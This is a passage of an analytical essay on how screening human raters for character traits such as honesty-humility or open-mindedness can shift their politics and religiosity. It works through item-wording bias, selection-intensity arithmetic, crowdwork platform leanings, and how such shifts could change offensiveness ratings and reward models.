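The size of the correlations in the short versions startled Stanovich and Toplak, who had found much weaker ones in more than a dozen of their own studies. Brevity can't be the cause, because short scales are usually noisier and noise weakens correlations. The comparison is still loose, because the studies used different samples and different measures of religion. The version with 50% belief items also had about as strong a correlation as the one with 71%.

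Stanovich and Toplak's explanation is that the items don't specify which belief to think about, so people choose their own example. A devout person may think of their belief in God, while a secular person may think of whether Pepsi is better than Coke. Most people also want to look reasonable, which encourages them to pick a belief they could easily give up. Stanovich and Toplak doubt that a secular person would say they were as willing to revise the belief that voting against Donald Trump in 2020 was a good thing. Religious and secular people could therefore be equally willing to revise comparable beliefs and still get different scores.

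When Stanovich and Toplak reanalyzed their older data in 2019, the items about revising beliefs correlated more strongly with religiosity and politics than the other items did. The other items predicted superstition and belief in conspiracy theories just as well, so the belief-revision items seem to have added religious skew without improving those predictions. In a new experiment, they found that the word "belief" affected religious people's answers differently and inflated the scale's correlation with religiosity and, to a lesser extent, with politics.

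Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) measured the size of the effect in a separate experiment, reported in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*. They randomly gave 539 Americans one of two versions of an eight-item scale. The revised version replaced "beliefs" with "opinions" in five items and reworded two others.

| Result | "Beliefs" | "Opinions" |
|---|---|---|
| Average open-mindedness, 0 to 100 | 56.7 | 65.5 |
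| Share at or below the scale's midpoint | 43% | 20.4% |
| *r* with religious belief | −.42 | −.20 |

The change in the average, about half a standard deviation, doesn't show bias by itself. As Pennycook and colleagues note, people may be more willing to change opinions, which can be matters of taste, than beliefs about facts. The fall in the correlation is better evidence of bias, because it shows that the wording mattered more for religious people. Noise doesn't explain the fall, since the two versions were about equally reliable (.72 and .74). If a developer selected the half of a pool that scored as more open-minded, about 36 of every 100 people admitted would be more religious than the midpoint with the "beliefs" version, and about 44 with the "opinions" version.

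The revised version still has a problem. Its last item, which comes from the NEO's openness to values facet, lowers the scores of people who rank loyalty to their ideals above open-mindedness. Loyalty is one of the binding foundations, so the item itself creates some of the correlation with moral outlook that a researcher might later report as a finding. In an earlier sample of 375 people, Pennycook and colleagues found that the "beliefs" version correlated −.54 with traditional moral values such as loyalty, authority and purity.

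Stanovich and Toplak now recommend a 13-item scale that omits the items on openness to values and replaces "belief" with "opinion" or "something I think". They estimate its reliability at .84. They wrote that the problem had not occurred to them, "perhaps because of our own secular biases", and that they would have noticed it sooner if the correlation had gone the other way.

Stanovich went further in *The Social Science Monoculture Doubles Down* (Quillette, 2021), arguing that psychology's errors always favour the same side. *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* also argues that a field with few conservatives can build liberal values into its methods. One case can't establish that errors always run one way, and a test written for employers worried about theft could easily err in the other direction. But the case is a good reason for developers to have religious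 and secular people, and people from the left and right, read a scale before using it.

The choice of examples can also bias a question, even when no word is ambiguous. The College Fix's *Study finds need for intellectual diversity in psychological sciences* quotes Stanovich and Toplak's comparison with research on tolerance. Conservatives look less tolerant than liberals when people rate a narrow range of social groups. The difference almost disappears when the list also includes groups that liberals tend to dislike, such as businesspeople, Christian fundamentalists and the military.

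### What remained after the repair

Stanovich and Toplak still put the correlation between open-mindedness and religiosity at −.20 to −.30 on scales without the faulty word, and the correlation with liberal politics at .20 to .40. These correlations could reflect a real difference in open-mindedness, or the scales could still be measuring liberalism instead.

To find out which, Stanovich and Toplak looked for attitudes on which liberals and open-minded people should differ (*Trust and Contested Beliefs*). They gave about 680 people the 13-item scale and measures of left-wing and right-wing authoritarianism. Liberals scored higher than conservatives on left-wing authoritarianism (correlations of about .3). If the scale only measured liberalism, people who scored high on it should also have scored higher on left-wing authoritarianism. They tended to score lower (−.195), and the negative correlation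 with right-wing authoritarianism was stronger (−.474).

The same division appeared on specific claims. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to believe that Trump's campaign staged the July 2024 attempt on his life (.343), but open-minded people were less likely than others to believe it (−.152). *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* (Dolan, 2026) also reports that liberalism and open-mindedness overlap but are different traits.

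These results make it unlikely that the scale only measures politics. But part of the remaining correlation may not be a real difference, because a scale can measure open-mindedness well and still contain a few items that favour one side. A developer can use the same method for any virtue by looking for something that honest or kind people, for example, should reject even when their political allies accept it.

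### Is avoiding luxury a virtue or a political value?

Most of the link between Honesty-Humility and left-wing views comes from greed avoidance and modesty. Much of the skew therefore depends on whether those two facets belong in a definition of good character, and no statistical test can decide that.

People who defend the facets can say that someone who badly wants money or status has more reason to cheat, and that someone who feels entitled to special treatment can more easily justify it. Dislike of greed is also not confined to the left. Christian and Buddhist teachers warned against the love of riches long before anyone spoke of left and right, and a religious conservative may find showy wealth as distasteful as a socialist does. On this view, people's character shapes their politics. The 33-country researchers explain the link in much the same way.

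Critics can reply that the items are about what people enjoy and think they deserve rather than what they do, so people can lose points for enjoying money they earned honestly. Someone who regards profit as a fair reward for serving customers has no reason to be ashamed of wanting it. Even modesty is open to dispute, since Aristotle thought it a virtue for people of great merit to claim great honour. In 2006, Roets, Van Hiel and Cornelis found that materialistic people scored higher on SDO. A defender would attribute this to greed, but a critic could say both questionnaires partly measure the same attitude to rank.

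The critics' case is stronger for greed avoidance than for modesty. A taste for good restaurants has no obvious connection with careless work, but a rater who feels entitled to more than other people may well think the rules don't apply to them.

The developer doesn't have to settle the moral question if it can find out whether these items help predict honest work beyond what the sincerity and fairness scores already predict. Tanner, Linder and Sohn (2022), in *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?*, provide a hint. Students at a French business school completed a personality survey and, three weeks later, played a game for real money. A "private citizen" could offer a "public official" a bribe that enriched them both at a third player's expense. Students high in Honesty-Humility gave less in bribes, even after the researchers controlled for how greedy the students were.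 So something in the scale besides greed avoidance must account for part of this result.

If the money and status items don't improve predictions of how carefully raters work, the developer has no job-related reason to keep them. If they do, the developer can defend them on that basis without claiming that enjoying luxury is wrong.

The developer should also ask people of different outlooks, for each item, whether agreeing with it makes someone a better person. When Aquino and Reed checked their nine traits, they reported averages only for the whole group. Averages by political and religious outlook would show which traits only one side considers essential.

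### Compare people with the same score on the other items

An item can be biased even when nobody spots a problem in its wording. Psychologists look for such items by testing for *differential item functioning*, in which people with the same level of a trait answer an item differently because of their group. The developer scores each person on the rest of the scale, sorts people into bands by that score, and compares how left-wing and right-wing people within each band answer the item.

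Suppose 500 applicants from each side answer two items, one about refusing bribes and one about not caring for luxury. The table shows the share who agree. (All the figures are invented.)

| Score on the other items | Number of people, left / right | Would refuse any bribe, left / right | Doesn't care for luxury, left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 / 200 | 40% / 40% | 50% / 30% |
| Middle | 200 / 200 | 60% / 60% | 70% / 50% |
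| High | 200 / 100 | 80% / 80% | 90% / 70% |
| Everyone | 500 / 500 | 64% / 56% | 74% / 46% |

Left-wing applicants score higher on both items overall. The 8-point gap on the bribe item disappears within each score band, so it exists only because more left-wing applicants scored high on the rest of the scale. On the luxury item, 20 of the 28 points remain when applicants with equal scores are compared, so something besides the shared trait is affecting the answers to that item.

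The comparison doesn't show what that something is. Right-wing applicants may read the luxury item differently, or they may enjoy luxury more but be just as honest. In the second case the item measures a real difference, and the developer has to ask again whether that difference has anything to do with virtue.

This method compares each item with the others, so it works best when most of the items are sound. It could have missed much of the fault in the open-mindedness scales, where half or more of the items used the same troublesome idea. If every item favours one side, people on different sides with the same score don't have the same level of the trait, and no single item stands out. Only a wording experiment or a measure from outside the questionnaire can reveal that bias.

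Short scales can also produce small gaps within bands even when a question is unbiased. Suppose the left really is 0.4 standard deviations higher on a trait, and the scale's reliability is .80. Left- and right-wing people with the same score will still differ by about 0.08 standard deviations in the trait itself, because measurement error puts some of them in the wrong band. With 500 people on each side, the margin of error on the overall gap within bands is about ±6 percentage points anyway.

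### Check that scores predict honest work equally well

The most useful test for a developer is whether left- and right-wing raters with equal scores behave the same way. This requires a record of behaviour, such as how often raters bill for answers they never opened or how careful they are when they don't know that someone will check their work.

Suppose that, among raters who score 3.5 out of 5, those on the left do 90% of the checked tasks carefully and those on the right do 94%. The scale would then underrate the right, and a cut-off of 3.5 would turn away some right-wing applicants who would have worked as carefully as left-wing ones who got in. If the figures were reversed, the scale would underrate the left.

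The scale might also predict conduct for raters on only one side. Rejecting low scorers from the other side would then reduce that side's numbers without improving the work. The developer can check for this by comparing the correlation between scores and careful work on each side. With 500 raters on each side, the margin of error on the difference between the two correlations is about ±.12.

To run this test, the developer has to hire a random group of applicants during a trial period, whatever their scores. If it tested only people who passed the screen, it wouldn't know what the others would have done.

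It also has to use behaviour that both sides consider wrong, such as charging for work that wasn't done. In the COVID-19 survey by McHugh and colleagues, moral identity predicted support for closing bars among American liberals but not among conservatives. Closing bars was itself politically disputed, so this result doesn't show that moral identity means little on the right.

### Reports from friends, and flattering answers

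Most people describe themselves a little too favorably. This distorts the measured gap between left and right mainly if one side exaggerates more than the other.

The 33-country researchers doubt that this explains their results. The HEXACO items have no political content, and a general habit of giving flattering answers should make people look better on every trait at once, but the six broad traits were only weakly correlated with each other. Such a habit also can't easily explain why people on the left scored higher on Honesty-Humility while people on the right scored slightly higher on conscientiousness.

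But people may exaggerate most about the qualities their own side admires. Someone on the left may overstate how little they care about money, and someone on the right how hard they can work. That would produce the same pattern. A standard questionnaire for detecting flattering answers could miss it, because it measures a general tendency to give such answers.

Reports from friends or former colleagues are a better check. The students Ashton and Lee studied agreed fairly well with close acquaintances about the students' Honesty-Humility. Suppose self-descriptions of the trait correlate −.21 with right-wing orientation. If the difference is real and friends are about as accurate as the people themselves, friends' descriptions should also correlate about −.21 with right-wing orientation. If the link comes entirely from exaggeration, friends' descriptions should show no correlation. A result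 in between would suggest both a real difference and some exaggeration.

Friends have biases too. Many share the applicant's politics and admire the same qualities, and a friend the applicant chose will want to help. It would be better to ask for several reports, including at least one from someone the applicant worked with but did not pick. Even these reports can't settle a dispute over what counts as a virtue, because a friend may confirm that someone loves luxury without thinking any less of them.

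### What researchers have checked so far

Studies have tested whether the three main measures predict behaviour. A search found no studies that compared how people on the left and right with the same overall score answer individual items, or that tested whether scores predict honest behaviour equally well on both sides.

| Check | Honesty-Humility | Agreeableness | Moral identity |
|---|---|---|---|
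| Are the items free of political attitudes? | Yes | Yes in HEXACO, no in the NEO's tender-mindedness | Yes, though the list of traits leaves out most binding virtues |
| Do scores predict behaviour? | Yes, in cheating and bribery games | Politeness does, in games about dividing money | Internalization does, in a school food drive |
| Do left and right answer items alike at equal scores? | No test found | No test found | No test found |
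| Do scores predict honesty equally on both sides? | No test found | No test found | No test found |

Honesty-Humility has the best support. Tanner and colleagues cite a large re-analysis of earlier studies that found a medium-to-large link between the trait and honest behaviour. This is good evidence that the scale measures more than political views, but it doesn't show that a conservative and a liberal with the same score are equally honest. The scale's average scores can't safely be compared between countries, and they may not be comparable between left and right within one country either.

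Some of the missing tests would take little extra work. The 33-country study already includes people's answers to every item and to a political question, so its researchers could compare the items without a new survey. Researchers who run cheating games could add the same political question at the end.

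## Calculate how far a cut-off shifts the pool

Suppose a developer admits the top tenth of applicants on a trait that correlates −.21 with right-wing orientation, as Honesty-Humility does on average in the 33-country data. The admitted raters will be, on average, about 0.37 standard deviations further left than the applicants, and the more right-wing half of the applicants will supply about 35% of them instead of 50%. The counts of left and right used so far cover the top-scoring half of a pool, so they understate the effect of a stricter screen.

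### The formula

The method comes from animal and plant breeding. Breeders need to know how much the next generation will improve if they breed only from the best, and *Selection intensity* gives their equation as a product of how strictly they select, how accurately they can judge an animal or plant, and how much the trait varies. A rater screen is simpler because no inheritance is involved. The admitted applicants bring their politics with them, so two numbers are enough:

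shift in average political orientation = r × i

i = φ(z) / p

- *p* is the share of applicants admitted, here 0.10.
- *z* is the cut-off, in standard deviations above the applicants' average score. On a bell curve, the top tenth begins at 1.28.
- *φ(z)* is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, e^(−z²/2) / √(2π). At 1.28 it is 0.1755.
- *i* is the selection intensity, or how far the admitted applicants' average score lies above the average for all applicants. Here it is 0.1755 / 0.10 = 1.755 standard deviations.
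- *r* is the correlation between the score and right-wing orientation.

A score one standard deviation higher on the trait goes with a position 0.21 standard deviations further left, on average. The cut-off therefore shifts the pool 0.21 × 1.755 = 0.37 standard deviations to the left.

Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix*, a page from a Dutch handbook on animal breeding, lists *i* for shares from 0.01% to 50%. The next table uses three of those values with a correlation of −.21.

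| Share admitted | *i* | Shift to the left (standard deviations) | Admitted from the right half of applicants | Admitted from the most right-wing tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.17 | 43% | 7.1% |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 0.29 | 38% | 5.4% |
| Top 10% | 1.755 | 0.37 | 35% | 4.6% |

Accepting the top tenth instead of the top half cuts the number of places by four-fifths but only about doubles the shift. So most of the skew occurs before the screen becomes very strict. A screen that rejects only the lowest-scoring fifth shifts the pool much less, with an *i* of 0.35.

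The same formula works for any outlook the developer has measured. Altruism correlated .20 with religiosity in the 33-country data, so keeping only the top tenth on altruism would make the pool about 0.35 standard deviations more religious.

### The ends of the range shrink most

If the applicants' politics follow a bell curve centred on zero, a top-tenth screen with *r* = −.21 admits raters whose politics form a curve centred on −0.37 and about 2% narrower. The old midpoint is 0.38 of the new standard deviations above the admitted raters' average, so the share of them to its right is about 35%.

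The most right-wing tenth of applicants were those more than 1.28 standard deviations above the old midpoint. That boundary is now 1.68 new standard deviations above the new average, and 4.6% of the curve lies beyond it. The right half has lost about three-tenths of its share, while the most right-wing tenth has lost more than half. A bell curve thins out quickly far from its centre, so the same shift removes a larger proportion of the people at the edge.

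| Correlation with right-wing orientation | Shift (standard deviations) | From the right half | From the most right-wing tenth | From the most left-wing tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −.05 | 0.09 left | 46% | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| −.21 | 0.37 left | 35% | 4.6% | 17.6% |
| −.30 | 0.53 left | 29% | 3.0% | 21.6% |
| .33 | 0.58 right | 73% | 23.1% | 2.5% |

The last row uses the American correlation for symbolization, the half of the moral identity scale about showing one's morality to others. Keeping only the top tenth of scorers on symbolization would cut the most left-wing tenth of applicants to a quarter of their original share.

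These shares can also be read as chances of getting the job. If 1,000 people apply for 100 places, applicants have a 10% chance on average. At *r* = −.21, someone in the most left-wing tenth has a 17.6% chance and someone in the most right-wing tenth has a 4.6% chance. That is a ratio of nearly four to one, even though the correlation explains about 4% of the variance in politics.

The loss at the ends is easy to overlook if the developer reports only an average. With a shift of 0.37 standard deviations, a pool of 100 would contain four or five people from the most right-wing tenth of applicants, compared with ten in a random draw.

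### Screens that combine two scales

A developer may well add two scores together. It should first convert each to standard deviations, because otherwise the scale on which applicants differ more will count for more. With equal weights, the total correlates with politics as follows:

r of the total = (r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2c)

Here *r₁* and *r₂* are the two scales' correlations with right-wing orientation, and *c* is their correlation with each other. If the developer gives the scales weights *w₁* and *w₂*, the formula becomes:

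r of the total = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂c)

Honesty-Humility correlates −.21 with right-wing orientation, and altruism correlates −.20. If the two traits correlate .40 with each other, the sum of their standardized scores correlates −.41 / √2.8 = −.245 with right-wing orientation, which is stronger than either scale alone. Selecting the top tenth of candidates on this sum then moves the pool 0.43 standard deviations to the left, and the more right-wing half of candidates makes up 33% of those selected.

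The total correlates more strongly with politics than either score does because some of the variation unrelated to politics, which makes up much of each score, cancels out when the scores are added, while the shared political lean does not. The effect is larger when the scales overlap less. If they were uncorrelated, the total would correlate at −.29 with politics and the shift would be 0.51. If they correlated at .80, the shift would be 0.38, hardly more than for Honesty-Humility alone.

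Two scales that correlate with political orientation in opposite directions partly offset each other. Conscientiousness, the trait of being organized and diligent, correlated .08 with right-wing orientation in the 33-country data, and a developer could reasonably want it in raters. If it correlates .20 with Honesty-Humility (again an assumed figure), the sum of the two scores correlates (−.21 + .08) / √2.4 = −.08 with right-wing orientation. The shift falls to 0.15 standard deviations, and the right-leaning half of candidates makes up about 44% of those selected. To remove the skew entirely, the developer would have to give conscientiousness about 2.6 times the weight of Honesty-Humility, and would then be selecting mainly for conscientiousness.

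The offset applies only to the left-right scale. Honesty-Humility and conscientiousness both have small positive links with religiosity, so a pool that looks nearly neutral politically would still tilt towards believers. The developer has to repeat the calculation for each outlook it cares about.

### Many pools lean left before any screening

The formula gives the shift relative to the applicants. If the reference population is the general public, the developer must also add the existing gap between the applicants and the public. On American crowdwork platforms, applicants already tend to lean left.

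The clearest recent figures come from Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*, which asked the same questions of 1,510 American adults on the research platform Prolific and 1,099 recruited through the polling company Ipsos. The Ipsos sample closely matched the census. The Prolific sample used the platform's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity.

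| Measure, November and December 2024 | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Average politics, from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative) | 3.14 | 2.83 |
| Standard deviation of politics | 1.07 | 1.22 |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |

The political gap of 0.31 points is 0.29 of the Ipsos sample's standard deviation, the same size as the shift from a top-20% screen at *r* = −.21. Recruiting on Prolific without a character screen may therefore produce a skew as large as a fairly strict screen would cause. Quotas on age, sex and ethnicity did not prevent this gap. *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* also reported that a Prolific sample balanced on age, gender and ethnicity had a higher share of Democrats than national polls.

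Older samples from Mechanical Turk also leaned left. Of the roughly 600 American workers in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), 47% leaned Democratic and 22.5% Republican. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), half of 334 American crowdworkers called themselves liberal or very liberal, and 24% conservative or very conservative.

The political lean varies with the kind of platform. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, tested 1,758 Americans from six sources in 2021. Three were crowdsourcing sites, where people pick tasks from a list, and three were panels, which invite people who have signed up for surveys. Middle-aged people on the crowdsourcing sites were more liberal and more Democratic than expected from a national election survey. Those on the panels were also more Democratic,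 but their ideology did not reliably differ from the national figure.

Panel participants, however, did worse than crowdworkers on tests of vocabulary, memory and sustained attention, and described themselves as less agreeable and less conscientious. A developer that wants attentive raters has good reason to prefer the crowdsourcing sites, and that choice may introduce some political skew before any screening for honesty.

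Hand-picked annotators can lean the same way. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022), the researchers trained 27 undergraduates for two months and kept the five who agreed most with the others and were most committed to the work. The annotators leaned liberal and came from wealthier families than average. These are all research samples, and a company that hires raters directly may attract different people.

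A screen would add to the leftward skew that Prolific's users already have. The combined shift is measured here in points on the five-point scale, because politics varied more among Prolific's users than in the Ipsos sample. With *r* = −.21, a screen that keeps the top tenth would move the Prolific average left by 0.37 × 1.22 = 0.45 points, to 2.38. The pool would then be 0.76 points left of the Ipsos average, or about 0.71 of that sample's standard deviation.

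But −.21 is an average over 33 countries, and the American correlation for Honesty-Humility is close to zero. At *r* = −.05, the screen would move the average by only 0.11 points, to 2.72. About three-quarters of the gap between the screened raters and the public would then come from the platform and a quarter from the screen. An American developer worried about political skew may therefore gain more from examining where it recruits than from arguing about the honesty questions.

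Screening on symbolization, which leans right, would first close the gap and then reverse it. If the developer admitted the top half, the average would rise to about 3.15, almost exactly the Ipsos figure. If it admitted only the top tenth, the average would reach 3.54, which would put the pool 0.37 standard deviations to the right of the public. The top half would match the public's average only because two opposite skews happened to cancel out, and the pool would consist of liberals and conservatives who are unusually keen to show others that they are good.

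### Forty raters are too few to judge a screen

The formula predicts the average result of a screen, but the average of a small group of hired raters can easily differ from that prediction by chance. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. With 40 people, the margin of error on the average is about 1.96 × 0.98 / √40 = 0.30 standard deviations. A screen with a true shift of 0.37 to the left could produce a group whose average is anywhere from 0.07 to 0.67 left of the applicants' average.

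Chance matters even more at the political extremes. At *r* = −.21, about 14 of the 40 raters should come from the more right-wing half of applicants, but anything from 8 to 20 would be unsurprising. About two should come from the most right-wing tenth, and there is a 15% chance that none will, compared with 1.5% if the 40 were picked at random.

The margin is wider still when a few people produce most of the data. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data in Anthropic's 2022 project, and the margin for 20 people is about ±0.43. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used only six annotators in Germany to label anti-immigrant comments on TikTok, which would give a margin of about ±0.8. The researchers did not ask about political orientation when recruiting, which they acknowledged as a limitation.

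The developer should therefore estimate *r* from everyone who applied. If 400 people apply for the 40 places, the margin on a correlation of −.21 is about ±.09, so the developer can predict the shift to within about ±0.16. That is nearly twice as precise as an estimate from only the 40 people hired. With 1,000 applicants, the margin on the shift falls to about ±0.10.

Calculating the correlation among only the hired raters would be misleading, because they all have high scores and a trait that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. In a group selected as the top tenth, a true correlation of −.21 shrinks to about −.09, and with 40 people the margin of error is more than ±.3. A developer that checked only its own staff would probably conclude that the screen was unrelated to politics.

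The average of the 40 people hired still matters because they will produce the ratings. If chance has left the group far to one side, the ratings may lean that way even though the rule was sound. The developer needs the correlation among applicants to decide whether to use the same screen again.

### When the estimate goes wrong

Using a correlation from the wrong country can cause the largest error. With a correlation of −.35, which is typical for Scandinavia, selecting the top tenth on Honesty-Humility should shift a pool by 0.61 standard deviations. With the American figure of −.05, it should shift the pool by 0.09. Applying the Scandinavian figure to American applicants would overstate the skew about sevenfold.

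In a pool that mixes countries, a single cut-off can also change the share admitted from each. If Danish applicants score higher than Americans, proportionally more Danes will get in, and the pool's politics will drift towards the Danish average even if score and politics are unrelated within each country. The formula can account for this if the developer calculates *r* on the whole mixed pool, but that *r* holds only for the same mix of countries. It is safer to apply the formula to each country separately and then average the results, weighted by the number admitted from each.

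Scores often don't follow a bell curve either. Among the alumni whom Aquino and Reed surveyed, a perfect score on internalization was only one standard deviation above average, so no cut-off could select a group that averaged 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If more than a tenth of applicants had perfect scores, the developer would have to choose among them by some other means, and *i* would be 1.0. With the New Zealand correlation of −.22, the shift would be 0.22 rather than 0.39.

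The remedy is to measure *i* directly by subtracting the average score of all applicants from the average score of those admitted, then dividing by the standard deviation of all applicants' scores. Multiplying *i* by *r* then gives the right shift for any distribution of scores, as long as politics changes at a constant rate as scores rise. The calculation fails if the rate varies, for example if low scorers differ politically from everyone else but the top tenth looks much like the next tenth.

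The shares are less reliable than the average because they also depend on political views following a bell curve. In a polarised pool, with many people at both ends and few in the middle, the real shares for the most right-wing and most left-wing tenths could differ substantially from the estimates. A developer with records of earlier applicants can apply the cut-off to them and count who would have passed. The count will be rough, since even with 1,000 applicants, only four or five people from the most right-wing tenth would pass at *r* = −.21.

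Applicants who hide their politics are harder to correct for. Suppose half the applicants are on each side, but 30% of those on the right decline to answer the political question and only 10% of those on the left do. Among those who answered, the developer would see 44% on the right before any screening. If refusals continued at the same rates after a top-tenth screen with *r* = −.21, it would see 30%, when the true share was 35%. Both figures are too low, but the apparent fall of 14 points is close to the real fall of 15. The estimate of the change becomes unreliable if refusing is linked to the character score, as it could be if the most honest people are also the most willing to state an unpopular view.

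If some applicants answer falsely by picking a political position at random, the correlation moves towards zero and the screen looks more neutral than it is. If people on one side pose as moderates, the developer will also underestimate how many of them the screen removes. Misreporting may already be a problem on survey platforms. According to one reader's summary, *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* compared 13,053 people and found familiar patterns, such as men's greater support for Trump, only in the more representative samples. Some people in the other samples may therefore have misstated who they were.

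Answers that people gave before they applied are probably more candid. *Introducing Connect by CloudResearch* (Hartman, Moss and colleagues, 2023) describes a recruitment platform that collects personality and other scale scores when people sign up and over time, separately from clients' studies. Clients can also set quotas by political identity, and machine learning is one of the platform's stated uses. A developer that recruited there could estimate *r* from the stored answers. Nobody would have shaped those answers to win a particular rating job, though some people may have shaped them to qualify for more studies in general.

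## Test whether the shift reaches the ratings and the model

A character screen can shift the politics of a rater pool without changing the model, because people of all outlooks agree about most of the answers they rate. The shift matters mainly on contested questions, such as whether a joke about race is harmful. Researchers have found clear links between raters' outlooks and their ratings on such questions. There is much less evidence on how much those ratings change a model, and no published study appears to have measured a character screen's effect on both the ratings and the model.

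### Which labels can change

Suppose 80% of the right half of the applicants favour a particular answer to a political question, but only 20% of the left half do. Raters picked at random would support it 50% of the time. A top-tenth screen with a correlation of −.21 cuts the right half's share of the pool to about 35%, and support then falls to:

(.35 × .80) + (.65 × .20) = .41

The change is larger if the developer collects five ratings per item and keeps the majority's choice. If *p* is the pool's support, the chance that at least three of the five raters favour the answer is:

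10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At *p* = .41 the chance is 33%, down from 50%. The table compares this item with two others.

| Share of each half who favour the answer | Support, random pool | Support, screened pool | Majority of five favours it, random pool | Majority of five favours it, screened pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the right, 20% of the left | 50% | 41% | 50% | 33% |
| 60% of the right, 40% of the left | 50% | 47% | 50% | 44% |
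| 92% of the right, 90% of the left | 91% | 90.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

The screen makes almost no difference on the last item, which nearly everyone judges alike. If a developer's raters mostly compare recipes and computer code, a political skew among them should have little effect.

Collecting more ratings per item makes the problem worse. With 25 raters from the screened pool, the chance that a majority favours the first answer drops to 18%, because a larger group reflects the pool's lean more reliably. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make a similar argument in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*: if stress pushes many raters' judgements in the same direction, averaging won't remove the effect, even when they work independently. Their paper offers a theory and a plan for testing it, but no data.

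Some developers train the reward model on every comparison instead of the majority's choice. A reward model that fits the answer's 41% support scores it 0.36 points below its rival. Trained on the random pool's ratings, the model would have scored the two equally.

### Politics and ratings of offensive posts

The size of the effect depends on how sharply left and right disagree about the items. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 American Mechanical Turk workers to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five contained swearing, and five used African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. The workers also answered questions about their politics and attitudes.

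| Rater's attitude | *r* with rating prejudiced posts offensive | *r* with rating prejudiced posts racist | *r* with rating swearing offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative politics | −.37 | −.44 | .17 |
| Traditionalism | −.21 | −.24 | .25 |
| Empathy | .29 | .29 | No clear link |
| Altruism | .38 | .44 | No clear link |

Conservatives were less likely to find the prejudiced posts offensive and more likely to object to swearing. A shift to the left would therefore make a pool stricter about prejudiced posts and more lenient about swearing. A developer that averaged ratings across all posts could miss both changes.

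Multiplying the pool's political shift by these correlations gives a rough forecast of how the ratings would change. A shift of 0.37 standard deviations to the left would raise the offensiveness ratings of the prejudiced posts by about 0.14 standard deviations (0.37 × .37) and lower the ratings of the swearing by about 0.06. But all the raters were American, and selecting the top tenth on Honesty-Humility would shift an American pool by only about 0.09, which would change the ratings of the prejudiced posts by about 0.03.

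A second study by the same researchers was closer to ordinary rating work, with 173 raters, 571 posts, and six ratings per post. Conservatives again judged posts in African American English more harshly, especially those containing a reclaimed slur, but the researchers found no clear link between politics and ratings of the prejudiced posts. This may be because the study had fewer raters, or because it measured each attitude with a single question. But the first study's correlations rest on only five posts of each kind, so they may not hold for prejudiced posts in general.

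### A trait can affect ratings directly

The forecast above assumes that a character score is related to ratings only through politics. The correlations for altruism suggest that this is wrong.

In the 33-country data, altruism correlated −.14 with right-wing orientation among Americans, so selecting the top tenth on altruism would shift an American pool about 0.25 standard deviations to the left. That political shift alone would raise offensiveness ratings of the prejudiced posts by 0.09 standard deviations. But altruism correlated .38 with those ratings, so the same screen should raise them by about 0.67 standard deviations (1.755 × .38), roughly seven times as much.

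The effect may be smaller in practice, for several reasons. The two studies used different altruism questionnaires, and Sap and colleagues found no clear link between altruism and ratings of prejudiced posts in their second study. People who like to describe themselves as selfless may also like to appear alert to racism. In the P1SCO study, annotators' personality traits were only weakly related to their labels.

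A developer may well regard stricter ratings of racist posts as an improvement. But it can't tell from the pool's politics alone how much a screen will change the ratings, so it needs to compare raters' character scores with their ratings.

### Moral concerns and ratings in 21 countries

The broadest evidence on moral outlook comes from *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a study of 4,309 people in 21 countries. Each person rated about 40 English-language comments on a five-point scale, from not offensive at all to extremely offensive, and then completed the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

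People who scored one point higher on care than their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the difference was 0.05 points. A screen that favoured either compassionate or religious people could therefore make a pool of raters stricter. But in the region that includes China, people with higher care and purity scores tended to give lower ratings.

These effects are small. Assume that a character score correlates .40 with care and that care scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Selecting the top tenth of raters by character score would then raise the pool's average care score by 0.42 points and its offensiveness ratings by about 0.06 points. Single ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5 points, so a 0.06-point shift would change only the closest majority votes.

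Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, while country and region together accounted for less than 4%. Personal traits could therefore have a large effect on ratings. But much of the individual variation may come from things a character questionnaire doesn't measure, such as how people use a five-point scale.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same raters, grouped them by moral profile and checked whether people in a group agreed with one another more than with outsiders. Only one of the six moral groups clearly did, compared with six of the eight world regions. On this evidence, a screen that changed which countries the raters came from could affect the ratings more than one that changed their moral profile.

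The paper also shows that regions disagreed more about comments that named a religious group or a sexual or gender minority than about other comments, even though the researchers had chosen many of the others because they were hard to judge. One commenter asked whether growing public support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian region found the comment offensive, while most in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia did not.

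### Ratings of AI-generated images

Social media comments are only a rough guide to ratings of AI outputs. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied 637 people recruited through Prolific, who rated the harmfulness of AI-generated images and could explain their ratings in comments. They wrote 5,372 comments on 1,000 images. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the moral foundations the comments drew on.

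Images received higher harm ratings when the comments used the language of care, equality or purity. The regression coefficients were .79 for care, .76 for equality and .85 for purity, apparently in points on the five-point harm scale. About a quarter of the comments contained moral language, although the instructions contained none, so people bring moral concerns to the task unprompted.

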